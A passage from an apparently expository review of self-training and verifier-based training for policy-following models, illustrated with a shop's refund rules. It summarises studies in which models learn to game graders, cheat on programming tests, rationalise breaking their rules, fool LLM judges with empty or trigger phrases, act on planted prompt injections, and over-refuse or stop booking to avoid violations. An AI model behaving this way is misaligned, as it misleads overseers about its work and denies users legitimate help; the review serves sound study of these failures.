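Kutasov and colleagues discarded the transcripts in which the model took the bait. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) used such failures. The student, Qwen3-8B, acted as an agent in AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks in which an attacker has planted instructions in the data the agent reads. Yu wrote a one-page policy for each area, and an existing system turned each policy into a program that allows or blocks each action. One rule allows payments only to recipients the account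 holder has named.

The student attempted each training task several times. The program marked every attempt that contained a forbidden action, and the benchmark's test recorded whether the attempt completed the task. Yu kept 30% of the users' tasks out of training and measured the results on those.

| Training | Attempts that broke a rule (%) | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2 | 12.4 |
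| Fine-tuning on successful attempts | 30.8 | 5.4 |
| Fine-tuning on successful attempts that broke no rule | 28.8 | 5.5 |
| Then preference pairs, rejected attempt failed but broke no rule | 31.9 | 6.5 |
| Then preference pairs, rejected attempt failed for any reason | 20.2 | 1.2 |
| Then preference pairs, rejected attempt broke a rule | 10.3 | 0.5 |

Adding the policy program to the success filter reduced violations by only 2 points, because most successful attempts already followed the rules. The large improvement came from pairs that contrasted a good attempt with a violation. The fourth row shows that preference training by itself did not help. Only 113 pairs produced the result in the last row.

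The student also did better under rules it had not trained on. When Yu left one area's tasks and policy out of training, violations there still fell from 34.8% to 16.7%. Perhaps the student had learned a general habit, such as not acting on instructions found in a document. Successful attacks, which the benchmark measures separately, fell too. This eases the concern that the same program supplied the training verdicts and counted the violations.

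However, in one training run, success on travel tasks that require the agent to change something, such as a booking, fell from 64.3% to zero, even though overall success did not fall. An agent can avoid breaking the booking rules by never booking anything. For the same reason, the shop would need to count wrongly refused refunds as well as wrongly granted ones.

Yu's result favours preference training over plain fine-tuning when a program can check the rule. The case for preference training is weaker with the shop's judge, because one in seven of the answers it rejects is correct.

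### Teaching a constitution, then rewarding its violation

A model that has learned its rules may later go through training that works against them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested this in three stages on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The constitution had five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The model did not have the last two preferences beforehand, so they show clearly whether the training worked.

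1. The model trained on 25 million tokens of documents about an assistant that follows the rules. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents, and a judge removed any that contradicted the constitution.
2. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote questions to which the rules apply, and gpt-oss-20b answered them with the constitution in its prompt. One judge kept answers that broke no rule and helped the user, and another dropped those whose reasoning relied on the model's built-in safety policy. The model then trained on 2,052 of these answers without the constitution in the prompt, along with 3,052 correct answers to mathematics and programming problems.
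3. In 60 steps of RL, an answer scored 1 if Claude Sonnet 4.6 found that it broke no rule and was helpful, and 0 otherwise. Answers to mathematics and programming problems also had to be correct.

The second and third stages form a propose-and-check loop. Only the mathematics and programming problems had correct solutions. To check whether an answer followed the rules, the judges could compare it only with the text of the rules.

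The model nearly always followed the preferences, choosing the listed cheese and the American company, which it had rarely done before. The rate of harmful answers to requests disguised as mathematics problems fell from 8.1% to at most 1.4%. The model also gamed the grading less often on short writing tasks, but not on a set of programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating.

The training did not help on a version of the test that includes the blackmail scenario. Khursheed and colleagues had trained three models on the same rules, with different reasons for following them. The original model took harmful actions in 2.4% of cases, and the three trained models did so in 9.6%, 6.5% and 3.7%. Only the first two increases were statistically clear. The original rate left little room for improvement, but the result shows that a model can learn its constitution's rules about cheese without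 behaving better in a situation the rules do not mention.

Khursheed and colleagues then used RL to reward the original and rule-trained models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems, and tested them on requests not used in training. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of the test requests and the rule-trained models to 60%. By 120 steps, the rates were about equal. Continuing to reward models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the change, but the rule-trained models still came to give harmful answers to 65% of the test requests. The rule against harm may have contributed little to the delay, since a model trained on a constitution without that rule showed a delay of about the same length.

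After RL, the rule-trained models still referred to their rules, but in 92% of their harmful answers the reasoning argued that the rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way in 34% of its harmful answers after the same RL. Researchers call this motivated reasoning because it supports a conclusion the model is already inclined to reach. Putting the constitution back in the prompt did not restore the refusals. If a shop went on to train its student model on customer satisfaction scores, the model's reasoning might similarly argue that a kettle used only once still counts as unused.

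In a second experiment, RL rewarded cheating on programming tasks. The original model's cheating rate on one test rose from 3% to 38%, and the rule-trained models learned to cheat as well. Mixing in questions about the constitution did not change this. On the short writing tasks, which were unlike the training tasks, the rule-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original.

These results look less encouraging than those of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution lasted through RL. But Kutasov and colleagues rewarded harmless behaviour during RL, whereas Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the opposite of what the model had learned. The two studies' findings about reasons also seem to conflict. Khursheed and colleagues found little difference between a constitution that gave no reasons, one that said its rules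 were binding because it assigned them, and one that justified its rules by American interests. But they varied the reasons in the document, while Kutasov and colleagues varied the reasoning in the answers. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model on each constitution, and their RL was deliberately artificial, with disguised requests making up half of each batch.

Later training can make a model follow its rules less closely, even when the training data is harmless. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) took two versions of Qwen3-32B that had learned to behave well in blackmail-type scenarios, and trained both on ordinary reasoning examples. Both drifted back towards the original model's behaviour. The version that had first been trained on documents about its rules drifted much less, although this was a single run. The shop should therefore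 repeat its rule tests after any later training, even if that training only teaches the student about new products.

### Making stated rules and behaviour agree

A model may also describe its own rules wrongly. Asked how it handles requests that encourage discrimination, Llama-3.1-8B said that it would not respond to them, and then complied with one. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained the model to remove such mismatches. The model states a rule for a type of request and, in a separate conversation, answers a request of that type. Several LLM judges, each given a different ethical theory, score how well the answer complies with the rule. Training minimises

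$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi(e, y)\,\big(\lambda \log p(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\log p(e \mid m)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the answer, $m$ is the question about how the model handles such requests, $e$ is the rule the model states, and $\phi$ is the judges' average score. Training changes the answers to fit the stated rules when $\lambda = 1$, and changes the stated rules to fit the answers when $\lambda = 0$.

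Changing the answers lowered the share of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench, a safety test, from 15.0% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. Changing the stated rules made them much better predictions of what Llama would refuse. Pres and colleagues had another model, Gemini, read each rule and write requests that Llama should refuse if the rule was accurate. Llama refused 36% of these before training and 92% afterwards. Agreement between the rules and the answers also rose on two categories of request that the researchers had left out of training, although the same judges supplied the training score and measured the agreement.

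A model can easily be consistent with its rules in useless ways, for example if its rule is to refuse everything and it does. In early attempts, the model often produced vague rules such as "be safe", which fit almost any answer. In response, Pres and colleagues asked for rules that specify what the model will and won't write and under what conditions, and penalised refusals that the rule did not call for.

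The rules in this method are the model's own, so a model can match them without following the rules it was given. If the shop's student outputs a rule that it refunds half the price of a two-item offer and then does so, it gets full marks, and the shop still pays out £15 for the saucepan. But if the student describes its rules accurately, staff could prompt it to state its rule for each of the 12 clauses and correct any rules that are wrong, which would take much less time than marking hundreds of answers.

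### Policies with reference answers

The checkers described above assessed answers using the text of the rules, a program built from that text (as in AutoIF), or a general notion of harm. None compared the answers with ones that people had marked as correct, so a checker could miss an error if it misread a rule in the same way as the student. Khursheed and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their main measurements with other judge models. This suggests that the judges are consistent, but it can't show that they read a rule as its author meant it.

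Customer-service benchmarks are an exception. For the retail part of τ-bench, people annotated the correct final state of the database for each of 115 test tasks (*Counsel*, 2026). The benchmark also checks that the agent gave the customer the required information, such as the price.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, ran an experiment on τ-bench that is close to the shop's loop. They wanted to remove long policy documents from the prompt, since some companies' documents run to about 50,000 tokens. They had Qwen-3-32B attempt the benchmark's 500 training tasks, then fine-tuned it on the 282 successful attempts. On the test tasks, the original model succeeded 26.96% of the time with the policy in its prompt, and the fine-tuned model succeeded 23.48% of the time without it.

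The researchers' full method did slightly better, at 28.70%. In this method, before the fine-tuning, the model sorts the policy into facts, expected behaviour, and simple and complex conditions, then trains on study material it writes for each type, such as paraphrases, questions and worked scenarios. The three percentages correspond to 31, 27 and 33 of the 115 tasks, so the differences are too small to rank the methods. The results suggest that training on accepted answers worked about as well as putting the policy in the prompt, but no better.

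Liu and colleagues also generated artificial policies, for which a program can determine every correct action. This let them vary how deeply the conditions in a policy are nested, as in "if the item is faulty, then if it is less than a year old". The table gives Qwen-3-32B's success rates in percent. The prompt included the policy only for the results in the first column.

| Depth of nesting | Policy in prompt | Fine-tuning, 5,000 examples | Fine-tuning, 30,000 examples | Full method, 5,000 examples | Full method, 30,000 examples |
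|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 41 | 78 | 67 | 80 |
| 2 | 62 | 18 | 42 | 35 | 57 |
| 3 | 53 | 13 | 36 | 27 | 47 |

With 1,000 correct examples, fine-tuning alone reached no more than 3% at any depth. The task is harder than the shop's because the student also has to learn about the database and the tools, which the policy document explains. Still, the student needed more examples as the conditions got deeper, and requests like the sale kettle, where several clauses apply, have deep conditions. For this model, keeping the policy in the prompt was better in every row.

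Training also made the model worse at following changes to its policy. When the prompt contained a new rule that overrode part of the learned policy, the fine-tuned model succeeded 0% of the time and the model trained with the full method at most 25%, compared with 53% for the original model with everything in its prompt. The full-method model's score on questions about the policy fell from 59 to 13 out of 100 as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 1,000 to 30,000. Liu and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning mostly taught it fixed solutions to tasks. A shop that changes its return window and only adds a note to the prompt might find that its trained model still applies the old window.

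The τ-bench experiment has reference answers, but Liu and colleagues removed the back-and-forth with the simulated customer, which had supplied most of the pressure. The studies that do apply pressure check conduct without reference answers. None of these studies trains a student on a few dozen marked decisions and many unlabelled queries, then tests it on clauses it has not practised under conditions that reward breaking them.

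## How do errors build up from round to round?

Suppose the shop switches to a cheaper checker, and the student answers each of the shop's 1,000 questions once, getting 30% wrong. The checker passes 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so it accepts 630 correct answers and 90 wrong ones. Of the 720 answers that go into training, 12.5% are wrong.

In general, if the student's error rate is $q$, the false-accept rate is $\beta$ and the false-reject rate is $\phi$, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

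$$c = \frac{q\beta}{q\beta + (1-q)(1-\phi)}$$

The formula is easier to read as odds:

$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\beta}{1-\phi}$$

Checking multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by $\beta/(1-\phi)$, which here is 0.3/0.9, or one third. This lowers the odds from 3 to 7 among all the student's answers to 1 to 7 among the accepted ones. As long as a checker passes a smaller share of wrong answers than of correct ones, the accepted answers are better on average than the student's full set.

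If the student made errors at the same rate as its training data, and the checker's two error rates stayed the same, the student would be wrong 12.5% of the time after one round, 4.5% after two and 1.6% after three. But the checker's error rates will change if it passes the same kinds of mistake every time, because those are the mistakes that survive.

### The error floor

The checker rejects 210 of the 300 wrong answers in the first round. These are detectable errors, such as refusing a refund for a kettle that broke on day 40. The 90 that pass are hidden errors, such as refunding £15 for the saucepan from the two-for-£30 offer. Suppose each round halves the detectable errors and leaves the hidden ones unchanged. The detectable errors would fall because the training data contains correct answers to such questions and no detectable errors.

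| Round | Detectable errors | Hidden errors | Student's error rate | False-accept rate | Answers accepted | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 90 | 30.0% | 30% | 72% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 105 | 90 | 19.5% | 46% | 81% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 53 | 90 | 14.3% | 63% | 86% | 10.4% |
| 4 | 26 | 90 | 11.6% | 77% | 89% | 10.2% |
| Limit | 0 | 90 | 9.0% | 100% | 91% | 9.9% |

The checker is the same in every row. Its false-accept rate rises because the student makes fewer of the errors it can catch. The student improves, and the rising acceptance rate makes the loop seem to be working well, but every batch of training data contains the same 90 wrong answers.

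The limit follows from the starting rates. Let $d_t$ and $b_t$ be the shares of questions with detectable and hidden errors after $t$ rounds of training, and let each round remove a fraction $r$ of the detectable ones. Then

$$q_t = b_t + d_t = q_0\beta_0 + (1-r)^t\, q_0(1-\beta_0) \;\longrightarrow\; q_0\beta_0$$

The floor is the initial error rate times the initial false-accept rate, here 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. More rounds bring the student's error rate closer to this floor but never below it. With the earlier checker, which accepts only 10% of wrong answers, the floor would be 3%.

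Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, derive this floor and add two effects that can move it:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t - \gamma\,(d_t - d_{t+1}) + \alpha\, b_t$$

The $\gamma$ term represents spillover. A student that learns to read the fault clause more carefully may also read the multi-buy clause better, which removes some hidden errors. The $\alpha$ term represents reinforcement, in which training on accepted wrong answers produces more answers like them. If a loop trains only on corrections of rejected answers, $\alpha$ is zero and the floor falls to $q_0\beta_0 - \gamma d_0$. A propose-and-check loop trains on accepted answers, so reinforcement can occur.

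With both effects, the student can improve for several rounds and then get worse. With the illustrative values $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the shop's 300 errors fall to 183, 128, 104 and 96 over four rounds, stay at 96 in the fifth and rise to 101 in the sixth. This happens because spillover fades as the detectable errors run out, while reinforcement continues. The number of answers the checker rejects falls in all six rounds, so it doesn't reveal the rise in errors. The formula lets hidden errors grow without limit, but real reinforcement would have to level off at some point.

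### Measurements on language models

Rajput and colleagues studied a system in which a cheap student model answers every question, a stronger model checks the answers, and a teacher model replaces the rejected ones. The students were Qwen2.5 models. The checker, GPT-4o-mini, received each math problem and the student's solution but not the correct answer, which the researchers used only to measure errors.

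On school mathematics, the false-accept rate rose from 0.12 for the student with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.55 for the one with 14 billion, and was roughly level from 7 billion upwards. Larger students made subtler mistakes. This gives a second reason to expect the rate to rise from round to round, because a student that improves may also make more convincing mistakes. The result doesn't show such a rise, since it compares different students before any training in the loop. Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern for a checker that worked without references, which rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

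On harder problems with the 7-billion-parameter student, GPT-4o-mini passed 42% of the wrong answers, while GPT-4.1, a stronger checker, passed only about 5%. However, GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected about 15% of the correct ones. A company that pays for a larger model to redo every rejected answer would lose most of the saving. The shop would lose only some training data, and fewer than 4% of its accepted answers would be wrong, so a strong checker is more worthwhile for the shop than for the company.

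The researchers then ran the loop itself, training the 7-billion-parameter student on the teacher's answers to rejected questions. The error rate of the answers delivered to users stayed near 3% in every round when measured by the checker, but the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. The true rate for a student that received no training stayed near 13%. Training made the student worse with each of the three teachers they tried, and eventually broke the format of its answers.

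Rajput and colleagues therefore never had a loop that improved the student. The floor requires such a loop, so it remains a theoretical result. Each run also used a single random seed. Because this loop trained on replacements for rejected answers and never on accepted ones, its collapse is weak evidence about whether the shop's loop would collapse. The gap between 3% and the true rate matters more, since it doesn't depend on how the student is trained. The shop needs its audit set to estimate its error rate, because the checker that filtered the answers will miss the errors it passes.

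The researchers tested training on accepted answers in a simulation only, where a simple classifier sorted inputs into ten classes. The predicted floor for the error rate was 33.4%. After eight rounds, the error rate of delivered answers was 24.9% when the student trained on corrections alone and 29.6% when it also trained on its accepted answers. Reinforcement raised the error rate, but spillover outweighed it and kept the rate below the predicted floor. The simulated student generalises easily from one input to another, though, and a language model that has misread a clause may not.

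### Random errors and repeated ones

Suppose the checker's mistakes were random. Each time the student answers £15 for the saucepan, the checker passes it with a probability of 30%, compared with 90% for the correct answer, £10. The correct answer earns more reward on average, so the student should learn to give it.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work this out for GRPO, the RL method that compares answers to the same question. If $p$ is the probability that the student answers a question wrongly, then

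$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2, \qquad J = 1 - \beta - \phi$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the scores. When $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out, and the checker's errors only slow this down. Training with $J = 0.5$ is estimated to take about twice as long as with a perfect checker. When $J$ is zero, the student learns nothing, and when $J$ is negative, wrong answers take over. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model that wrote Python programs, accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

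In practice training stops at some point, so a delay can also mean a worse model. In one of these experiments, Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored 20.8 with perfect verdicts. At $J = 0.3$ it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts.

The shop's checker has $J = 1 - 0.3 - 0.1 = 0.6$ on average over all questions, but $J$ can be negative for some of them. If the checker passes every wrong £15 answer about multi-buy returns and still rejects 10% of the correct ones, then $J$ is −0.1 for those questions. The same equation predicts that the wrong answer will spread on those questions, even as the student improves on others.

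Real checkers make a mixture of random and repeated errors, and these don't always build up. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families on programming tasks whose tests accept some wrong programs. The share of wrongly accepted programs stayed flat in two families and drifted down in the third. The tests were too lenient, but on average they still separated right programs from wrong ones. The errors were concentrated in certain tasks, and Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrongly accepted programs. The shop could similarly look for the few clauses on which its checker is worst.

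The results are worse when the reference answers repeat the student's own mistakes. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced the correct answers to 12,769 mathematics problems with wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They then trained the same model by RL on mixtures of correct and wrong answers. The model scored 1.5 points lower with 10% wrong answers than with all correct answers, and 9.8 points lower with 100% wrong answers.

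Earlier studies had found RL surprisingly tolerant of wrong labels, but Zhu and Kang showed that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong labels in the dataset they examined were correct. They also explain that a model's own mistakes are so harmful as labels because the model already tends to give those answers. It therefore earned 149% more reward on the wrong labels than on the correct ones and soon stopped trying alternatives, which they call a confirmation bias loop. Given several attempts at each problem, the model trained only on wrong labels solved fewer problems than it had before training.

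Five newer RL methods did not fix this. With half the labels wrong, they did about as well as plain GRPO and scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean labels. One of the five corrects for known error rates, and the researchers gave it the true rates. Such a correction assumes errors are spread evenly over the questions, but a model's own mistakes are concentrated on the questions it misunderstands.

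Human mistakes can do similar damage. Zhu and Kang checked 600 database questions with annotated answers and corrected 372 of them. Models trained on the original answers were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones. So the shop should have a second employee review its 60 marked decisions before it builds a checker on them.

### When the majority vote collapses

Majority voting takes its labels from the student itself, and in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, training with it eventually collapsed on the hardest set of problems. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) explains why and finds that the problem is general.

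Let $p$ be the probability that the student gives the majority answer. RL usually includes a penalty for moving away from the current model, and $\kappa$ is the strength of that penalty. If training on one set of votes ran to its end, the odds on the majority answer would become

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\kappa}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Real updates go only part of the way, but in the same direction. The factor $e^{1/\kappa}$ is the same whether the majority is right or wrong. If the majority answer to a question stays the same, $p$ approaches 1, and the student ends up always giving the answer it gave most often at the start.

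In experiments by He and colleagues, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems at first kept up with a model trained on the true answers. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. The researchers tried five ways for a model to reward itself, including rewards for confidence, and adjusted four training settings for each. Nearly every version eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

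They also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. In two it switched from a wrong answer to the correct one, and in one it switched from the correct answer to a wrong one.

Majority voting can produce mostly correct rewards even when most of the majority answers are wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. The student's wrong answers varied so much that few matched a wrong majority, and the rest correctly scored zero. Training makes the answers more alike, so wrong answers become more likely to match a wrong majority and be rewarded. In one of He and colleagues' runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps.

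The shop would have less protection from the start. A refund request has only three possible decisions, so wrong answers will often agree, which is less likely on a mathematics problem with many possible wrong answers. Damage can also fail to show up in the average score. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, average accuracy stayed flat or rose while three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7% of them.

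A shop with 1,000 questions may avoid collapse. He et al. found that training on small, narrow datasets did not cause collapse, even when the majority answers were all wrong. In a related experiment, a model trained on a single problem that it kept getting wrong still learned to solve two other problems. But even without collapse, the shop may still teach its student the wrong refund for a saucepan.

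### How much a model gains from checking itself

Loops can also stop improving long before they collapse. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compared rounds in which a model checked its own answers with rounds that used the true answers. The task was a logic puzzle about people who always tell the truth or always lie, which gets harder with more people. Gemma 3 models trained on puzzles with two or three people and were tested on puzzles with two to eight.

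The model proposed several solutions to each puzzle and judged each one several times. A solution passed if a large enough share of its judgements were positive and failed if a large enough share were negative. The model then learned from pairs of passing and failing solutions by preference training. The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model. Where the researchers tried several thresholds, it shows the best result.

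| Training | All puzzles (%) | Puzzles with 6–8 people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 10.3 |
| One self-checked round | 40.7 | 17.5 |
| Two self-checked rounds | 43.3 | 20.3 |
| Three self-checked rounds | 44.1 | 19.7 |
| One round with true answers | 46.6 | 21.4 |
| One self-checked round, then one with true answers | 53.2 | 30.2 |
| Two self-checked rounds, then one with true answers | 52.6 | 25.0 |

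Most of the gain from self-checking came in the first round. The later gains were about as large as the variation between repeated tests. With the other three thresholds, the third round scored below the best second-round result. On the hardest puzzles, the third round added nothing. A single round with true answers beat three self-checked rounds.

In another experiment, Qi and colleagues first trained the model on the easy puzzles and then on puzzles with four or five people, using true answers for the second set. The model reached 53.3% whether its first round had used true answers or its own judgements. A developer with a limited number of true answers may therefore do best to save them for the last round. However, these experiments had a true answer for every training puzzle in that round, while the shop has only 60.

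The benefit of self-checking depended heavily on model size. The 1-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing, and most thresholds made it worse. The 12-billion-parameter model did much better when it could revise a rejected solution and learn from the pair. It reached 52.8%, compared with 53.6% for one round with true answers. This is the best case for a loop without references, on puzzles with one correct solution and unambiguous rules. On more open-ended problems, the 4-billion-parameter model gained only about 1 to 3 points. The shop's questions are more like those problems, since staff have to decide what a clause means.

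### Buying the right labels

If wrong votes cause the collapse, removing them should prevent it. *When Self-Belief Misleads* tested this by leaving out every question the majority got wrong, and training stayed stable. Finding those questions normally requires the true answers, so it looked for the questions where a label would help most.

Their measure is the difference between the weights that GRPO would give a question's answers under the true label and under the majority vote:

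$$s = \lVert A - \tilde A \rVert_2$$

In the example of the shop's sale kettle, five of the student's eight answers offer an exchange and three offer a refund, so the vote pushes the student towards an exchange. If staff say a refund is correct, every weight changes sign, and $s$ is 5.66, the largest value possible with eight answers. If staff say the request should be refused, which none of the answers does, the true label gives every answer a weight of zero, and $s$ is 2.83.

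For the saucepan, $s$ is zero because all eight answers offer £15 and so score the same as each other under either label. GRPO therefore gives no update from them, and the shop would never select this question for labelling using $s$. Skipping it is reasonable in RL, where unanimous mistakes do no further harm. But a loop that fine-tunes on accepted answers would train on all eight, so the shop should not rely on $s$ alone.

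The full method estimates $s$ before the developer buys any labels. A small classifier predicts whether the majority is right, using signals such as the answers' agreement and length and the model's internal activations. The method trains on the votes predicted to be most reliable. For the other questions, a second classifier predicts $s$, and the developer buys labels for those with the highest predicted $s$ and drops the rest. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests for three Qwen3 models.

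| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority vote | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Majority vote, with true labels for a random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Full method, with true labels for a selected 20% | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True labels for every question | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Randomly chosen labels barely helped here because most of the wrong votes stayed in the training data. When the researchers dropped all the votes and trained only on the labels they had bought, the random 20% gave better results than it had with the votes included. Part of the full method's success therefore comes from the questions it leaves out. For the shop, 20% would be 200 marked requests, more than three times what it has.

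### Weights, fresh starts and extra checkers

A developer can also keep doubtful answers but give them less weight. *When Self-Belief Misleads* weights each vote it trains on by the estimated probability that the vote is right. The paper doesn't report the effect of this step alone.

Gupta and Joshi describe a more direct test, in which a checker with access to tools influenced the majority vote. Only 25% to 39% of the answers it approved were correct. Giving approved answers extra weight still beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding rejected answers made results worse. A checker that is only slightly better than chance at identifying the correct answer can change the result of a close vote, but when used as a filter it discards too many correct answers. With the sale kettle, giving double weight to the three refunds would turn a 5–3 defeat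 into a 6–5 win. Weighting can't help with the saucepan, because there is no other answer to favour.

Retraining from the original model each round removes old errors from the weights, but hidden ones such as the £15 refund can return through the new data. Rajput and colleagues retrained from the original model each round, on all the data collected so far, and their students still collapsed. This shows that retraining from the original model doesn't always prevent collapse, but it is only weak evidence about other loops because their students were trained on corrections of rejected answers.

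Adding checkers lowers the error floor if they miss different errors. In the simulation by Rajput and colleagues, four checkers with independent blind spots, any of which could reject an answer, cut the error rate of delivered answers from 25% to 14%. Real judges are far less independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading LLM judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. A program that tests the refund sum would probably help more than a second LLM judge that reads the multi-buy clause the same way as the first.

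In the simulation, checking a random 40% of answers against the truth and adding the corrections to the training data lowered the error rate only to 22%, since most of these checks went to answers that the checker already handled well. This is another reason for the shop to start with the clauses its references don't cover.

The simplest protection is to stop early, which requires some trusted answers outside the loop. In *ErrEval*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find faults in computer-written questions. Each round added labels on which the model and a second checking model confidently agreed. People checked a selection of the uncertain labels throughout, but nobody checked the confident ones, which is where a mistake like the £15 refund would be. Performance on a separate development set began to fall in the fifth round, so the researchers kept the model from the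 fourth.

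## When does the student learn to fool the checker?

The £15 refund for the saucepan comes from a misread clause, and the student would offer it whatever the checker did. In reward hacking, the checker's errors change what the student writes. Suppose the shop's judge is too lenient with answers that open by promising to follow the rulebook. The student sometimes writes such an opening, and training makes it more common because those answers are more likely to pass. Eventually the student may open every answer this way and apply the clauses carelessly, because its answers pass anyway.

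The student can learn to fool the checker only if its answers already sometimes contain the feature that triggers the checker's mistake, since training reinforces only what the student samples. The checker must also reward answers with that feature reliably enough for them to compete with correct answers.

### Errors planted in an arithmetic checker

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested these conditions by adding errors to a checker that otherwise made none. They used RL to train two students to add and subtract decimal numbers. The checker was a program that compared each answer with the correct one, and each run gave it one kind of error. The table shows percentage accuracy on 500 new problems. Before training, the students scored 20.6% and 16.2%.

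| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes any result within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer with a certain polite opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer that names a certain programming language | 0.6 | 2.0 |

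Random errors did little damage, and the students learned to avoid the format that the checker rejected. The last two rows differ because each word came with its own style of writing. Students that used the polite word mostly still worked through the sum, while those that named the programming language wrote something that looked like code, followed by an invented output.

To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues averaged the weights that a perfect checker would have given to answers containing a trigger $t$:

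$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of sampled answers that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ is the GRPO weight of answer $y$ under correct verdicts. A negative $C$ means answers with the trigger are worse than average. The researchers then trained OLMo with 51 three-word phrases as triggers. Two had almost the same $C$, −0.13 and −0.14. The first appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's answers, and accuracy fell to 2%. The second appeared in 5.9%, and accuracy reached 89%, because the phrase faded before the student could exploit it.

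Reliability mattered as much as frequency. When the programming language's name fooled the checker only 80% of the time, training slowed but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the students did not exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker. This is probably because a trigger that always works earns as much reward as a correct answer and takes less skill, while one that works half the time earns half as much on average. In the equation for random errors, $J$ among answers with the trigger is 0 when the trigger always works and 0.5 when it works half the time.

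The checker's overall false-accept rate predicted the damage poorly. The researchers halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, allowing them on only one side of the correct result. The checker made fewer mistakes, but the students ended up worse, probably because the errors all pushed them in the same direction. A shop whose checker accepts refunds slightly above the right amount, but not below it, would teach its student to overpay.

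### A judge with the reference in view

In these experiments the researchers chose the triggers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found triggers that arose on their own when a training run collapsed. They were training a 7-billion-parameter model by RL, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B judging each answer given the question and the reference answer. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained model's answers were the same short phrase, which introduced a line of reasoning but included none. The judge passed about 90% of the model's answers.

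The researchers then gave a range of judges ten responses with no content, such as a punctuation mark or a phrase that introduces a solution. Averaged over five sets of questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of them, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. These judges are now old, but they did not look weak at the time. Qwen2.5-72B was 94.3% accurate on a standard benchmark for judges that compare answers with references. Accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how easily a student can fool a judge.

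Larger judges were not reliably harder to fool. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted only 12.6% of the empty responses. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of the student's. Removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on school mathematics from 87.6% to zero, which fits this explanation. On broader questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority of five verdicts helped some judges and made others worse.

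The shop can block empty answers with a program that rejects any reply without a decision and an amount. Its four-line references also include the facts of the case, so the judge could compare an answer with a reference without seeing the customer's message. Neither measure stops a complete, plausible answer that is wrong.

### Which loophole the student finds first

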